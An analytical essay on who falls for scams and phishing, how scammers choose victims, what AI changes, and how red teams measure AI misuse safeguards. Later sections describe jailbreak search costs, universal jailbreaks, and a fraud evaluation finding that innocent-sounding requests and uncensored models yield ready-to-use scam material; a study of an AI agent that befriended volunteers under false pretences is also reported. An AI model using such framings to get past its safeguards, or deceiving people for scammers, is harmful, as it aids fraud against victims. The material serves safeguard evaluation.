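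Some employees may click repeatedly because they are consistently more susceptible than others, or because clicking once changes how they behave later. At this university, each click opened a page of advice, and the researchers suggest that a mistake without consequences might make some employees bolder. In a simple statistical model, employees who clicked were 11.6 percentage points more likely to click next time. When the researchers accounted for stable differences between employees, the effect fell to 1.4 points, so they attribute 85–90% of the persistence in clicking to those differences.

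Their preferred model, which also allows for each employee's changing history of clicks and reports, estimates the effect of a click at 7.1 points. Stable differences would then explain only about 40% of the 11.6 points. The researchers regard 7.1 as a likely upper bound, because no model removes stable differences completely, and they think the true effect lies between the two models' estimates. Stable differences clearly matter, but whether they explain most of the repeated clicking depends on where in that range the true effect lies.

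Fitting the beta distribution to the two click rates gives an estimate of inequality. If each employee had a fixed susceptibility drawn from this distribution, the difference between the rates would equal 1 / (α + β + 1). The two rates, which differ by 10.8 points, give α ≈ 0.86 and β ≈ 7.4. The average employee would then click on about 10% of messages, and the most susceptible tenth on about 33%. This estimate attributes the whole gap to stable differences between employees, so it probably overstates how unequal they were.

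A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 percentage points if the two emails shared no persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 11.1 points if they used exactly the same tactics. Someone who is easily fooled by one kind of message may therefore be close to average for another.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system who received up to eight monthly test phishing emails in 2023. Employees were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training or to none, and training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

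It is tempting to conclude that the careless half of the staff clicked and the careful half did not. But the right comparison is with a staff of identical people. Ho and colleagues report how many employees received each email and what share clicked, which works out at about 7.5 emails and 0.95 clicks per person. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, the results would have looked roughly like this:

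| Number of clicks | Actual share of employees | Share if all were alike |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 56% | about 65% |
| At least 2 | 25.9% | about 24% |
| At least 3 | 9.8% | about 5% |
| At least 4 | 3.5% | about 1% |

If all employees had been equally susceptible, more than 56% would have clicked at least once, so that figure is not evidence that half of them were especially susceptible. The evidence of inequality is that several times as many people clicked four or more times as would be expected by chance. The tenth of employees who clicked at least three times made about a third of all the clicks.

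That is much less concentrated than in the mail-fraud records, where 9% of the victims made about 61% of the payments. One likely reason is that the hospital sent everyone about the same number of emails, while the mail-fraud businesses could keep writing to people who paid. The comparison is loose, because eight emails limit how often anyone could click, and paying a stranger differs from clicking on a link. But it suggests that differences in how often people were contacted explain a good part of the extreme inequality in the mail-fraud records.

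The choice of email made a larger difference than anything known about the recipient. Only 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8%, or 17 times as many, clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. At the university, people who had just clicked on one email were only about twice as likely to click on another as people who hadn't. A previous click is an imperfect sign of susceptibility, so the true differences between people are larger than this twofold gap. Still, an employer that tested its staff only with the password email would have found almost nobody susceptible.

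Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, looked for traits that repeat clickers share. They surveyed people at a university and then sent them four phishing emails and four harmless ones over four weeks. The repeat clickers spent less time working online but checked their email more often. They also enjoyed effortful thinking less and believed more strongly that they controlled what happened to them. With only four phishing emails per person, though, chance could easily have put someone in the wrong group.

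### Are older people more susceptible?

An earlier review, *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, found that fraud victims were, if anything, less common among older people, though many people assume that scams mainly affect the old. The review also warned that the evidence was too weak to settle the question.

Findings on age and fraud depend on the source of the data. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch et al., 2026) reviews the research and finds that older people generally report fewer scams than younger people in surveys and complaint databases. Studies that use records from scammers or the police tend to find the opposite. Older victims may be less willing to admit a loss or may not realise they have had one, and surveys often leave out people with dementia. Gallup found similar rates of victimisation across age groups.

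Unreported losses could be common. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* reports on a survey that asked known victims how often they had paid scammers in the past year. Of these, 34.6% reported no payments, while 1.2% reported 50, the highest number the questionnaire could record. Some of those who reported none may have stopped paying, and others may have hidden or failed to recognise their losses.

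Even in the scammers' own records, the effect of age is modest. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), which uses the same four databases, found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, and victims under 30 were 24% less likely. Langton and colleagues report that people in their 80s were 15% of the victims whose age the psychics had recorded but made 27% of the payments, so they paid about twice as often as the other victims. Chronic victims of all ages paid about 16 times as often as everyone else in the databases, so most of the inequality is within age groups.

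A trait can also make people more exposed to fraud but less susceptible to it. *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* uses a survey of about 36,200 people, of whom 59% had encountered fraud. Younger people were more likely to encounter it, but those who lost money after an encounter were older on average than those who didn't. A count of victims by age would mix these two effects. Both effects were small, and age explained about 0.2% of the variation in who lost money after an encounter.

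The same survey may help explain why studies disagree about income. People who had encountered fraud had more assets and higher incomes than those who hadn't, but among those who had encountered it, finances made no difference to who lost money. Wealthier people might therefore be overrepresented among victims in some countries simply because scammers approach them more. Other findings don't fit this explanation. Gallup found more victims among people with lower incomes, and Hanoch and colleagues cite studies that link fraud to high income, to financial insecurity or to neither.

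The evidence on education is equally mixed. In some experiments with sweepstakes letters and investment offers, better-educated people were less willing to respond, but in several surveys they were more likely to have been victims, especially of investment fraud. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that scammers may seek out educated people for their money, and that education may make people too confident of spotting a fraud. Financial knowledge doesn't reliably protect people either. The evidence on impulsiveness is more consistent. In most of the studies Hanoch and colleagues review, people with less self-control fell for scams more often.

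Much of the disagreement disappears when researchers separate scams by type. According to the review, older Americans report more losses to fake technical support and prize scams, while younger adults report more losses to fake online shops. Job scams pose the greatest risk to people aged 18 to 44. Older victims also tend to lose more per scam. In complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024, the median loss was $1,450 for people aged 80 and over, compared with $450 to $500 for those aged 20 to 59. Old age could therefore raise the expected loss even if it did not raise susceptibility.

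### A bad moment

Hanoch and colleagues describe a 46-year-old dentist who got a call, apparently from the local police, about missed jury duty. He really had ignored a jury summons a month earlier. Afraid of arrest, he bought $400 in gift cards and read out the codes, and a shop assistant stopped him as he was about to buy more. The same call might not have worried him in another month.

Psychologists often explain such cases with the elaboration likelihood model, which distinguishes careful thinking about an argument from quick reliance on cues such as an official title. Fear, hurry and distraction push people towards the quick route. Scammers try to create all three, but some people are already hurried or distracted when the message arrives. In interviews that the review cites, people who had paid scammers with gift cards recalled being busy at work, just waking up or rushing to an appointment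 when the message came. One of Gallup's interviewees said her father was issuing the payroll when he changed an employee's bank details in response to an email.

Stories like these can't show how much moments matter compared with lasting traits, because they leave out people who had equally bad days but received no scam message. Repeated attempts on the same people could show it. Suppose nobody is permanently susceptible, but everyone spends 1% of the time in a state in which a message has a 20% chance of success, and the chance is 0.1% the rest of the time. If each person gets one message, about 0.3% pay, the same as in the invented population. After 100 messages at unrelated moments, however, 26% would have paid at least once, compared with 10% if the same people were always the susceptible ones. If susceptibility did depend only on the moment, a list of past victims would also be useless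 for predicting who will pay next.

Real populations probably lie between these extremes. A brief lapse can't explain why some households were still sending money years after the records in the seized databases ended, although a long period of loneliness or illness might explain some of these cases. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues report that hundreds of employees avoided seven test emails and clicked on the eighth. Some may have clicked because the eighth email was of a different kind, and others because it reached them at a bad moment.

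### What a sample of older people can miss

Age is a weak guide to who will fall for a scam message. An evaluator testing an AI system's safeguards against scams might still recruit older people as the susceptible group, as Heiding and Lermen did. Age is easy to check, and older people can lose a great deal.

Suppose that older people make up a quarter of the invented population and are twice as likely as others to belong to the susceptible 1%. Then 1.6% of older people are susceptible, and the other 98.4% are as hard to deceive as anyone else. A random sample of 100 older people has a 20% chance of including no susceptible people. Even a perfect test of the older group would miss the 60% of susceptible people who are younger.

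The older group would average about 0.42%, compared with 0.3% for the whole population and 20% for the people the evaluator was looking for. Past behaviour is a better guide to susceptibility than age, though it partly reflects exposure to scams. Older people are a sensible group for testing prize and technical-support scams, but for fake job offers an evaluator would do better to recruit working-age job seekers.

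## How do attackers choose victims, and what does AI change?

Scammers who send the same message to millions of people have little reason to choose among them. Choosing starts to matter when they have to spend time or money on each person.

Junk email is the extreme case. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took control of part of a network of infected computers that was sending spam, and changed the links in the spam to lead to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. About 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, or one per 12.5 million emails. Filters blocked many of these emails, so people who saw one tried to buy more often than that. Still, if each purchase had earned $100, the spammer could have spent at most 0.0008 cents per email without losing money, which is too little to look up a recipient or even read a reply.

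### The cost of talking to the wrong person

Other scams need weeks of correspondence. In an advance-fee scam, for example, the scammer promises a fortune and then asks for one payment after another to release it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, models the scammer's problem. A share d of the population would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each payer brings a net gain G, and each person who doesn't pay wastes effort worth C. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

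d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, the gain from a payer must therefore be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

When pursuing everyone would lose money, the scammer has to choose. Suppose the scammer gives each person a score based on whatever is visible, such as their job or how they write, and pursues everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises the hit rate (the share of payers whom the scammer pursues), but it also raises the false-alarm rate (the share of non-payers whom the scammer pursues). Lowering it further is worthwhile until the extra payers bring in no more than the extra non-payers cost. At that point:

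increase in hit rate / increase in false-alarm rate = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots hits against false alarms. The curve is steep when the scammer pursues only the best prospects and flattens as the cut-off drops. If payers are rare or failures are expensive, the right side is large, so the scammer has to set a high cut-off and give up on many people who would have paid.

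In Herley's main example, the score ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time, and a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. If 10% of people would pay, the best strategy reaches 82% of them. If only 1% would pay, it reaches 34%, so a tenfold drop in payers cuts the number of victims 24-fold. If an attack is worthwhile only at scores 1,000 times as common among payers as among non-payers (a required slope of 1,000), the scammer reaches only 0.2% of payers. The rest are just as easy to deceive, but finding them would cost more than they would pay.

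### Why mention Nigeria?

In a catalogue of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Scammers could have named any country, and many people associate Nigeria with this scam.

Herley argues that sending the first email takes almost no effort, while answering replies takes a lot, so the email's wording is the scammer's main chance to screen people. An absurd story puts off people who would have written back for two weeks and then become suspicious. In Herley's account, a more believable email would attract more people who pay, but also so many who reply and never pay that profits would fall.

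This fits the model, but Herley didn't compare the results of different letters. Scammers may also just copy letters that have worked before.

The evidence of screening is more direct in romance-baiting. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they had to find out a person's age, job, family situation, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. Their team then dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts.

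### When effort gets cheaper

If AI writes the replies, C falls. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in 1,000 would pay, that each payer brings a net gain of $2,000, and that the scammer's score is as good as in Herley's example. The table shows the most profitable strategy at three levels of cost.

| Cost of each failure | Payers pursued, out of 1,000 | Non-payers pursued | Share of those pursued who pay | Profit | Profit from pursuing everyone |
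|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 358 | 14,800 | 2.4% | $0.42 million | −$18 million |
| $2 | 818 | 182,000 | 0.4% | $1.27 million | about zero |
| $0.20 | 985 | 642,000 | 0.15% | $1.84 million | $1.80 million |

If each failure costs $20, the scammer needs a way to choose victims to avoid ruin. When the cost falls to 20 cents, choosing adds only about 2% to the profit, so there is little reason to send an opening letter that scares off sceptics. The additional victims are people the scammer used to ignore because they looked like poor prospects.

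The number of victims nearly triples while the success rate drops from 2.4% to 0.15%. Someone tracking only the success rate might think people had become better at spotting scams.

AI could also improve the score, for example by searching the web for information about each person. If failures still cost $20 but the score ranked payers above non-payers 99% of the time, the scammer would pursue 828 payers and 9,500 non-payers, and 8% of those pursued would pay. The scammer would find about as many victims as at $2 per failure with the weaker score, but would approach about 10,000 people instead of 183,000. AI can therefore make scammers more selective if it mainly improves their information, or less selective if it mainly lowers their labour costs.

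Cheaper attempts also help scammers who start with little money. Herley notes that if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, a scammer with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before anyone pays. At 20 cents per attempt, the same money would cover 50,000 attempts, of which about 50 would succeed.

One defence Herley suggests is adding more decoys, which are people or programs that pose as promising victims to waste scammers' time. Decoys would deter scammers less if AI did the scammers' work, because each one might waste, say, 20 cents of computing instead of $20 of labour. Defenders would then need very many of them.

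### Lists of past victims

Herley points out that scammers looking for rare payers need a very good score to make a profit, but they need data on many payers to develop one. A list of people who have already paid a scammer avoids this problem, because many of them will pay again, as the mail-fraud records showed.

Such a list raises the amount a scammer can profitably spend on each target. In the invented example, pursuing everyone in the general population stops being profitable once a failed attempt costs more than about $2. If 10% of the people on a list would pay, the limit is $222. That is enough to cover slow human work, so past victims would be attractive targets even without AI.

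Some scams target people who have already lost money. In a recovery scam, someone posing as a lawyer or an official offers to get the money back for a fee. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 10,516 complaints about recovery scams linked to cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion. That sum may include losses from the original scam. Recovery scammers don't necessarily need a list of past victims, because an advertisement offering to recover stolen money will mostly attract people who have had money stolen.

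### Experiments with personalised emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI can research individuals and write to them. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect marketing emails. A program built on language models searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed an email to match. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same rate as for an email written by human experts. The rate for a generic scam email was 12%. When a person checked the AI's work and corrected it where necessary, the rate was 56%.

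The researchers needed about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand. The program cost about four cents per email.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The participants had also stated their university and field, which made them easier to look up. The experiment doesn't show that personal details make an email more effective, because the experts sent one general offer of research work to everyone in their group, and it did as well as the emails written for individuals. The researchers expect a shared email to work less well on a more varied population but didn't test this.

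*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment with 112 people, found click rates of 30–44% for emails written by GPT and 69–79% for emails that followed an expert method. AI seems to have caught up within a year, but partly because the experts' emails did worse the second time. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, so current ones may well do better.

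In 2024, Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure borrowed from ordinary marketing. An expert's email would then earn about $1.73 on average, but the half hour of work behind it would cost $2.74 even at Russian wages. An AI email would earn about the same, cost five cents and take a minute of someone's time. After spending $16,120 to develop the program, a scammer would break even at about 10,200 recipients, or about 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to a payment.

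These estimates leave out the work that follows a click, which can be the most expensive part of a scam. They also assume that the scammer can't tell the recipients apart. Five cents is about 6,000 times what the pharmacy spammers could have afforded per email. Personalised emails are cheap enough to send to a whole town, but not to hundreds of millions of people at spam's success rate.

### An AI that makes friends

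Conversation is the attacker's main work in romance-baiting. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers each chat by text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that delayed its replies, made small typing errors and started conversations itself. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

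The human partners had six hours of training and took part as part of their regular work, so they may have been less skilled and less motivated than real scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, which could explain some of the gap. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out by most people, but weak evidence about how much money it could take.

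All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But insiders also said that using trafficked workers still cost less than paying for an AI to run the conversations. AI had made these operations' workers more productive, but it had not yet made long conversations almost free. If it does, the operations could afford to keep writing to the slow and doubtful people they currently drop.

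### Many small targets

Herley's model implies that people are safer when they are vulnerable to different scams. In the example where the scammer reaches 34% of payers, suppose the payers were split into 20 separate groups, each vulnerable to a different scam. The required slope would rise about twentyfold, and the scammer would reach only 2% of payers. But if C also fell to a twentieth, the required slope would return to its old value and the scammer would again reach 34%.

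In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect language models to have a similar effect on computer crime. Hackers have mostly attacked software with millions of users, because finding a flaw in a program with a few thousand users cost too much for the likely return. After breaking in, they have usually encrypted the victim's files and demanded a ransom. Many people would pay more to keep a particular secret, but searching each victim's files for one took too long.

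The researchers tested such a search on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. A model also found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching for passwords and similar data with the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional tool.

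An attacker who works this way doesn't have to choose victims in advance. The AI looks for the most effective threat against whoever has been hacked, so people who would have ignored a standard ransom demand may become more susceptible. The experiment measured only what the model could find, so it is unknown how many of them would pay.

### What the police figures show

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The true shares are probably higher, because many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI. The bureau's comparison of complaints from people over 60 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so it can't show a trend.

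The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,000 in the others. Complaints that mention AI are more often about investment fraud, where losses are large, so the gap does not necessarily mean that scammers use AI to pick richer or more susceptible victims. Within investment fraud, the average was $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $117,000 in the others. In romance scams, the averages were $30,000 and $40,000, respectively.

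INTERPOL (2026) reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, show the same ratio for revenue rather than profit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, scam operations with payment links to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without. Larger operations may be more likely to buy AI tools, in which case the tools would explain only part of the difference.

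The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations generated 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. The AI-linked operations had nine times as many daily transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue, so their average transfer was about half as large if both kinds of operation ran for about equally long. This suggests that the extra revenue came from more transfers rather than a better choice of victims.

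Chainalysis also sees signs of better targeting in the average loss in the crypto scams it tracks, which rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to Investment Executive. But the average would also rise if the more expensive kinds of scam became more common, or if scammers became better at getting money from the same kinds of people.

### Evidence for the scattergun

The best evidence against widespread targeting comes from OXIL Research's *Rethinking Scam Prevention*, which analyzed 28.6 million signals about internet domains from 2025. It used AI to estimate which groups each signal was relevant to. The general population came first, with 34% of the total relevance, and older adults came eleventh. Groups such as people with mental health conditions accounted for only 2.7%, although the scams aimed at them were more precise. *Rethinking Scam Prevention* calls the overall pattern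 a "scattergun approach".

This is strong evidence that most scam websites don't address a narrow group, but weaker evidence about who receives the links. A scammer can send the address of an ordinary-looking fake shop to a list of past victims, and the domain will look the same as if the whole country had received it. Domain data also can't show what happens in private chats, where romance-baiting takes place.

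Herley's model also predicts that when first contact is nearly free, scammers will contact everyone and start choosing victims when people reply. The bait can also affect who responds. Gambling made up 48% of the signals that were most clearly relevant to a particular group, and a fake gambling site attracts gamblers even if its operator advertises it to everybody. The OXIL findings are therefore evidence against scammers usually picking out vulnerable people before making contact, but they are compatible with a great deal of selection afterwards.

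### How to tell whether targeting is increasing

Data on complaints and losses can't show whether scammers are increasingly targeting susceptible people, because they leave out those whom scammers contacted without success. Email providers and phone companies could measure who receives scam attempts. If targeting were increasing, a growing share of attempts would go to people who had responded to scams before.

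The number of people pursued per victim would also help. In the invented example, it starts at 42. Cutting the cost of a failure to $2 raises it to 224, while the better score lowers it to about 12. If AI both cuts that cost and improves the score, the effects could cancel out, so this number is more informative alongside the cost of an attempt and the total number of people pursued.

Better targeting would lower the number of people scammers pursue per victim, but so would more persuasive messages, even if scammers chose people at random. Employers could separate the two effects by sending harmless copies of real phishing emails to randomly chosen colleagues of the employees who received them. If the original recipients clicked much more often than their colleagues, the scammers probably chose them well. This test works only for emails without personal details.

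Researchers could also set up decoy email addresses, answer scams from half of them, and count how many new scam attempts each half receives. Repeating this every year would show whether scammers are making more use of past responses.

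## How do red teams measure the weakest point of an AI system's safeguards?

Scammers who want an AI system's help can choose the system and the wording of their request as carefully as they choose their victims. To test a safeguard against them, a red team has to search for its weak points as they would. What the team finds depends on its skill, how long it searches and what it counts as a success.

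### Saying which attackers a safeguard must stop

The AI Security Institute divides the evaluation of misuse safeguards into five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. It describes its safeguards. Some keep attackers out of the system, some stop people with access from getting harmful answers, and some keep the others effective over time.
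3. It gathers evidence from red teams, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks, and has outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people find new jailbreaks after a system's release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justifies the decision.

The first step accounts for the attacker's effort. No test could show that users can never get help with fraud, but a red team could test whether a person with no technical skills, five accounts and a week to spare can get a usable scam letter. Having only five accounts limits the number of attempts, because the company will close accounts that send too many suspicious requests. The developer chooses the attacker's resources and the pass mark, so two developers could follow all five steps and still disagree about what counts as sufficient.

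### From one attempt to a reusable jailbreak

The simplest red-team score is how often a single attack attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports this rate for jailbreaks used to get help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed on 5.7% of chemical and 6.2% of biological attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of chemical attempts. These rates aren't comparable with failure rates on plain requests, because an attempt may be a whole conversation and the attacks come from public competitions.

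If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 13% of the time at a per-attempt success rate of 1.4%, and 44% of the time at 5.7%. The earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that this calculation can be far off, so a red team has to measure success within N attempts for the N it cares about, or make further assumptions to predict it.

Measuring success within N attempts doesn't account for how difficult or risky those attempts are for the attacker. Someone trying to send a hundred requests from one account may have it closed after the tenth, but someone running the model on their own computer doesn't face that risk.

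Red teams also measure how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each, testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on the later one, where they had to develop a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so their success rates alone would not have shown the roughly fortyfold difference in time.

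The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, so asking how much work it takes to make a safeguard fail is more useful than asking whether it can fail.

Expert hours measure only how long it takes to find a jailbreak the first time. If someone spends seven hours finding one and posts it online, the next user can copy it in a minute. Automated tools can also replace some of the experts' time with computing. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even when a jailbreak works, the model may give answers that are wrong or that a beginner can't use.

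*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures in dollars the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

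These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who refined the attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An attacker who finds a finished jailbreak on a forum pays nothing for it.

Universal jailbreaks matter most to someone who needs many different answers, but a scammer who wants one letter needs only one request to work. The AI Security Institute found that even within a single category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A model could therefore withstand a $14,000 search for a universal jailbreak and still write a particular scam letter for anyone who asked. FAR.AI didn't test fraud, and the Institute usually found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, so the high cost of finding universal jailbreaks probably overstates how well the same models resist scammers.

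No single number fully measures a safeguard's weakest point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal is modeled on CVSS, a scale that computer security experts use to rate software flaws.

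### Turning hours into harm

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to bypass may deter a casual user but not a determined one. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer could estimate this difference in deterrence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

The developer gives a red team a representative set of harmful requests and records how many each member fulfils over time. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Members can start with the easiest requests and use anything a real attacker could, including jailbreaks from social media or the black market. They earn more if they succeed, and they shouldn't own shares in the developer.

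Banning testers would slow the search for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts but adds a time penalty to their record whenever they would have been banned. The penalty is based on how long another red team takes to get a new account.

The next step is to estimate how many people would put up with such delays. Clymer and colleagues call a novice's whole project an attempt, although it lasts more than two weeks and may involve many requests. The expected harm per year is

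a × D × (average chance that a project succeeds)

where a is the number of projects per year and D is the damage from each success. The chance of success depends on how long a person keeps going. Suppose a project needs r answers, the person can use Q answers a day, and getting past the safeguards for all r answers takes E(r) days in total. Then

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

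The safeguards don't make the project impossible in this model. They delay it, and some people give up.

For example, suppose 100 people start a project each year. Each needs 30 answers and can use one a day, and 10% of those who get all 30 succeed. Forty would persist for at least 30 days, 38 for at least 32 days and 5 for at least 90 days. Without the AI system, 0.3 projects would succeed per year. The table compares two safeguards that each take two days to get past for the first answer.

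| | No safeguards | Two extra days for every answer | Two extra days, then a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days needed | 30 | 90 | 32 |
| People who persist | 40 | 5 | 38 |
| Successes per year | 4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Successes added by the AI system | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

A red team that recorded only the time to the first failure would give both safeguards the same score, even though one prevents almost all the added harm and the other prevents very little. The safety case therefore uses the whole curve of requests fulfilled over time.

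The number of attackers matters as much as their effort. If ten times as many people started projects, the harm in every column would be ten times as large, even with the same safeguards. A developer with a growing user base could therefore exceed its risk limit without any new jailbreak.

New jailbreaks will appear, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release. In one illustrative simulation, a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes about three months to exceed the limit because each misuse project takes a long time. A developer that always improves its safeguards or restricts access within one month would act in time.

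That reasoning doesn't apply well to fraud. A scammer needs only one letter, can send it the same day, and may pass the jailbreak on to others. The researchers say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. For mass-mailed scams, a developer would have to estimate how many people receive each letter and how much they lose, instead of the weeks of work a novice puts in.

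### The fraud evaluation

Mai and colleagues wrote sequences of requests for three scenarios (romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft). For each scenario, they wrote requests for a criminal without technical skills, a technically skilled one and an organised group. Each sequence had twelve requests, two for every stage of the fraud. They wrote one version that stated the criminal purpose openly and another that gave an innocent-sounding reason, and tried each with and without simple, ready-made jailbreak instructions.

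The study produced 20,088 evaluations of fourteen models, which the researchers ran five times each. Police and policy experts helped write a six-point scale for how directly a criminal could use an answer. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2, a draft that needs more work 3, and ready-to-use material 4. Scores of 5 and 6 are for tools that carry out tasks themselves. Another AI model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders somewhat less than they agreed with one another.

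Of all answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, about 6% scored 3, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. The researchers also graded how much more the answers told a criminal than a basic web search would. By that measure, 67.5% added nothing and 7.5% gave detailed guidance of a kind usually found only in specialised communities.

The choice of model made the largest difference to how usable the answers were. Innocent-sounding requests scored 0.86 points higher on average than openly criminal ones. For identity theft, the average rose from 1.17, close to a refusal every time, to 1.89. The criminal's level of skill mattered little, and the ready-made jailbreak instructions had almost no effect. The researchers didn't test more advanced jailbreaks, which would probably have done better.

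The overall figure of 5.6% averages over choices that a scammer would make deliberately. A scammer who found that innocent-sounding requests work better would not keep sending openly criminal ones half the time. The answers also vary by chance. When the researchers repeated a request to the same model, it refused in one run, citing malicious intent, and supplied technical details in another.

### Who gave the usable answers?

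The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the same study, reports that 5 to 7% of answers looked ready to use or showed specialised insight. It says these came "almost entirely" from open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) whose safeguards had been weakened or removed.

The figures in the full paper are hard to reconcile with that. The two "uncensored" models, whose safeguards others had removed, gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers. But the researchers tested many of the other models at several settings. The number of evaluations implies 31 combinations of model and setting, and only two of those were uncensored models. If each combination produced the same number of answers, the uncensored models gave about 6.5% of all answers and only about a quarter of the ready-to-use ones. Even if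 each model had produced the same number of answers, the uncensored models would have given 57% of the ready-to-use ones.

The other twelve models must then have given ready-to-use material in about 4.4% of their answers. Some of these answers may have been misgraded, and some probably came from open-weight models whose safeguards were weak but intact. Still, the problem doesn't seem to be confined to modified models.

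The study supports the researchers' conclusion that AI gives fraudsters little help without advanced jailbreaks, but it could also be read as showing that AI gives ample help to anyone who picks the model with the weakest safeguards. If answers were independent, a scammer would need 12 requests to an uncensored model for a 95% chance of at least one ready-to-use answer, compared with 67 to the other models.

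The larger number matters mainly because a company can notice 67 suspicious requests and close the account, while nobody monitors a model running on the scammer's own computer. The second reading is therefore more accurate for a scammer who needs only a letter.

"Ample" is too strong for more demanding kinds of help, because very few answers from any model scored 5 or 6. The two uncensored models, both small, gave detailed guidance in 10.7% of answers, not far above the overall 7.5%, so removing their safeguards made them much more willing to help but only slightly more informative. The study also had no comparison group of people working without AI, so it can't measure how much a scammer gains even from a ready-to-use answer.

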